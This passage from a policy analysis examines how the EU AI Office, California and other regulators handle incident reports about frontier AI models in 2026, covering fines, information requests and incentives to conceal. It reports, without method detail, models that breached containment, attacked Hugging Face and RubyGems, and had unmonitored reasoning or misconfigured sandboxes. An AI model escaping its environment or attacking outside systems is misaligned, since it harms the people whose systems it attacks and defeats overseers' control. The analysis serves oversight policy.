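| Responders let the hacking test continue on 27 June | **Best chance**, by challenging the decision that day | Too slow | Too slow |
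| OpenAI didn't monitor agents' reasoning in that test | Possible | **Best chance**, by comparing the monitors with a list of all tests | Possible, if the company allowed it |
| Anthropic's test environments had internet access by mistake | Possible | **Best chance**, by testing the environments | Possible |
| Anthropic's classifiers had a gap for 11 months | Possible | **Best chance** | Possible |
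| Anthropic's public report sounded more certain than its private one | Possible for anyone who had read both | Possible | **METR caught it**, almost 12 weeks later |

The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after the June alert, so only staff could realistically have prevented it in that time. An earlier audit might have helped by getting OpenAI to monitor the test properly. METR was best placed to challenge Anthropic's public wording, since employees who had read both versions may have had little reason to complain about a phrase that made their company look safer.

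Independent investigation also works only at companies that let investigators in. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments, but not xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The public knows about most of the 2026 incidents because companies investigated themselves and published the results. A company's silence about incidents is very weak evidence that its models have behaved well if no outsider has looked at its records.

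## What regulators do with reports and how they enforce the duty

METR could examine only what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share. The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and a company that refuses risks a fine. But the EU AI Act doesn't specify what the Office must do with an incident report. Article 73 requires national authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report about a high-risk AI system. Article 55 has no equivalent requirement, so the Office could leave a report unanswered.

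### From a report to a fine

Under Article 78, the Office must protect trade secrets and source code, and may ask only for data it strictly needs. The Act doesn't require it to publish incident summaries or warn other providers. It could presumably still issue a general warning without revealing a company's secrets.

If a report raises questions, the Commission can take several further steps, mostly through the Office.

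| Step | Article | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Request better safeguards | 93 | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | The step is necessary and appropriate |
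| Fine the company | 101 | The company intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored a requested measure |

Suppose Fennick reports that its new filter would have stopped the attack on Halden, and the Office asks for the test results. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. If the results are unconvincing, the Office can consult the AI Board and then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The testers can use an API or, if necessary, the source code.

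If the testers easily get past the filter, the Commission can ask for better safeguards and, in a serious case, ask Fennick to take the model off the market. Fennick could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the case.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but it doesn't mention Article 55. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission can use Article 93 to make a provider file a missing incident report. The Commission can still ask for the same facts under Article 91 or fine the provider for not reporting.

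Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, Fennick could be fined up to €60 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and takes into account commitments the company made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

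### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Commission can also act without a report from the company. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, according to the Commission.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the strictest tier. The alert must include the provider's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board and decides whether to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

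An alert could start from a research paper or a newspaper article, which is useful when a company has missed an incident or kept quiet about it. But the experts may struggle to justify an alert, since the best evidence is usually in the company's logs.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models. It has since contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The announcement mentions no qualified alert. When the panel met again on 23 November, it was still working out the scope of its initial work on subjects such as evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

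### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She wouldn't name the companies, but said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. It wanted to know:

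- how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing their models;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv. Under a similar procedure in EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple request" without being fined but may not give a misleading answer.

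Virkkunen returned to the subject in two October speeches, both quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic of the requests was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 14 October, in Dublin, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, again without naming a company. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that she also said on 9 October that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

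The press named the companies first. In *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by their models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. According to Constantin's summary of that article, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

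The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November and said they covered every case in which a model had breached containment. It also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk, who cites Rapporteur.

The newest report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), cites a Bloomberg story of 4 December in which anonymous sources said the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open in December or January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

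| Date in 2026 | Step | How firmly it is established |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests for information | Virkkunen confirmed the requests; the exact date comes from a lawyer for AI providers |
| 9 October | Scientific Panel's special meeting on loss of control | Official |
| October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents | Press reports at first, official since 25 November |
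| October | The Office finds the companies' voluntary documents insufficient | Press report only |
| December or January | Formal proceedings may open | Press report from anonymous sources |

The October requests go further than the reporting duty. A company doesn't have to report a failed escape that harmed nobody, but the Commission asked about all breaches of containment. A company that leaves one out of its answer risks a fine for giving incomplete information, and the Commission wouldn't have to prove that the event was a serious incident. Such requests seem a promising way to learn about near misses, although the Commission may not notice an omission unless somebody outside the company knows about the event.

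### Reported and unreported incidents

OpenAI's report to the AI Office on the Hugging Face break-in isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline or included everything the Code requires.

In early September, the Commission urged AI developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework meant to speed up its reporting of misaligned behaviour. Two days later, Euractiv reported that a spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

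The missing report doesn't prove a breach, and the Commission has not publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the reporting duty. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies would probably reply that the Act exempts research.

OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't punish it for what happened in July, because the attack on Hugging Face ended almost three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The argument would be weaker for a failure that continued into August, such as a report that was still missing.

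Critics want the Commission to move faster. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) asks it to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026).

Starting with requests for information is defensible because Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a company's compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission has less justification for waiting when it suspects a systemic risk, because the Act then lets it evaluate a model without first finding the company's documents inadequate.

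### California's reports and its lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't appear to have published how many critical safety incidents companies have reported in the first year of SB 53. From 2027, the law requires the office to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

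Few companies are large enough to fall under the law, and its definition of an incident is narrow. If the office received two reports this year, it could hardly describe either in detail without identifying the company. The number of reports alone would still be informative, because having none after the break-ins of 2026 would suggest that the legislature had set the threshold too high.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Because it rests on foreseeable harm, the claim resembles an ordinary liability claim more than an SB 53 complaint about a missing report.

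OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". In August it conceded that it had missed early signals, which would be useful evidence for the state whether or not the lawsuit relies on it. If the case reaches discovery, OpenAI would have to hand over documents that could tell the state far more than the few sentences an incident report requires. But other companies' lawyers may conclude that OpenAI would have been safer if it had published less.

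### Whether regulators have enough expertise

The AI Office has fewer than half the 100 AI safety staff that the Code's chairs recommended. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit. Uuk summarises a late-September New York Times article that also put the unit at about 40 people and reported that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

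If the strictest tier covers 5 to 15 providers, as the chairs assumed, 40 people would work out to roughly three to eight per provider. Those people would have to read Frameworks and Model Reports as well as investigate incidents. The AI Office could run only a few investigations at once like METR's at OpenAI, and it would need a large computing budget for them.

The Office does have relevant expertise. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission. Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can call on the Scientific Panel.

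Some of the Office's methods are still at an early stage. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, the kind of work Accenture has agreed to do at Anthropic.

The American states have less specialised agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, though it includes the state's cybersecurity centre. It may be well placed to act on a warning that a model is about to cause physical harm, but judging whether a model deceived its developer requires different expertise.

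New York has a better starting point because its Department of Financial Services has supervised banks' and insurers' cybersecurity since 2017 and receives reports of their cyber incidents within 72 hours. The new AI office can learn from that work, but it will still need people who understand how frontier models behave. Illinois can rely partly on the independent audits that its law will require from 2028, if the auditors are good.

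### Whether fines encourage reporting or concealment

Without a penalty for hiding an incident, a company that hides one may risk only embarrassment. But if a report is likely to lead to a fine or a lawsuit, the company has a reason not to write it.

Data protection offers some evidence that legal pressure increases reporting. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, received about 14,000 reports of personal data breaches in roughly the first year of the GDPR, up from about 3,300 the year before, according to its *GDPR: One year on* (2019). The GDPR introduced higher fines and a general duty to report at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the fines. Many of the reports were also of little use, since only about 17.5 percent required action from the organisation and fewer than 0.5 percent led to an improvement plan or a fine.

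In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while US regulators were already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the new breach secret for about a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the US states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the investigation. The threat of punishment didn't get Uber to report the breach honestly, and may well have been a reason for hiding it.

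Aviation has tried to protect people who report incidents while punishing those who don't. A 2001 Danish law made aviation staff's reports confidential and largely free of penalties, but failing to report remained an offence. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the year before the law to 980 in its first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the aviation safety group GAIN. In the United States, pilots and others who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

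The Danish increase is too large to be a coincidence, though confidentiality may have mattered as much as protection from penalties. The increase also came from individuals reporting their own mistakes. Pilots who stay silent do so to protect their careers, whereas an AI company may do so to protect a product launch worth far more than any fine. The closest equivalent in an AI company is an engineer who closes a genuine alert by mistake, and the company could protect that engineer without any change in the law.

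*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that hospitals' internal systems captured only about 14 percent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. It attributes this partly to staff who misunderstood what counted as harm, a problem that neither fines nor immunity would fully solve. AI companies could miss incidents for the same reason, since "serious incident" and "critical safety incident" are both hard to interpret.

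The evidence is consistent with a rule that punishes concealment severely and treats prompt, complete reports leniently. The EU has only part of this. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company both for not reporting an incident and for the failure that caused it. The Code's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing doesn't protect the company from a fine for that failure. The Commission could promise lower fines for companies that report early. It already does something similar in competition law, where the first company to reveal a secret cartel can escape a fine altogether.

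Such leniency should have limits. A company that keeps repeating the same dangerous mistake shouldn't avoid a penalty by reporting it each time, and people harmed by an incident should still be able to sue.

The size of the fine may also matter less than the chance of discovery. Suppose Fennick, whose maximum EU fine is €60 million, thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught if it hides an incident. Its expected fine is then at most €6 million in the EU and at most $100,000 in California, where the maximum is $1 million per violation. If reporting would delay a launch at a cost of €10 million, neither fine would change a purely financial decision. If the chance of discovery rose to one in two, the expected fine could reach €30 million in the EU but only $500,000 in California. Independent researchers discovered the RubyGems incident, and protecting such researchers and whistleblowers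 could encourage reporting in Europe as much as a higher fine would.
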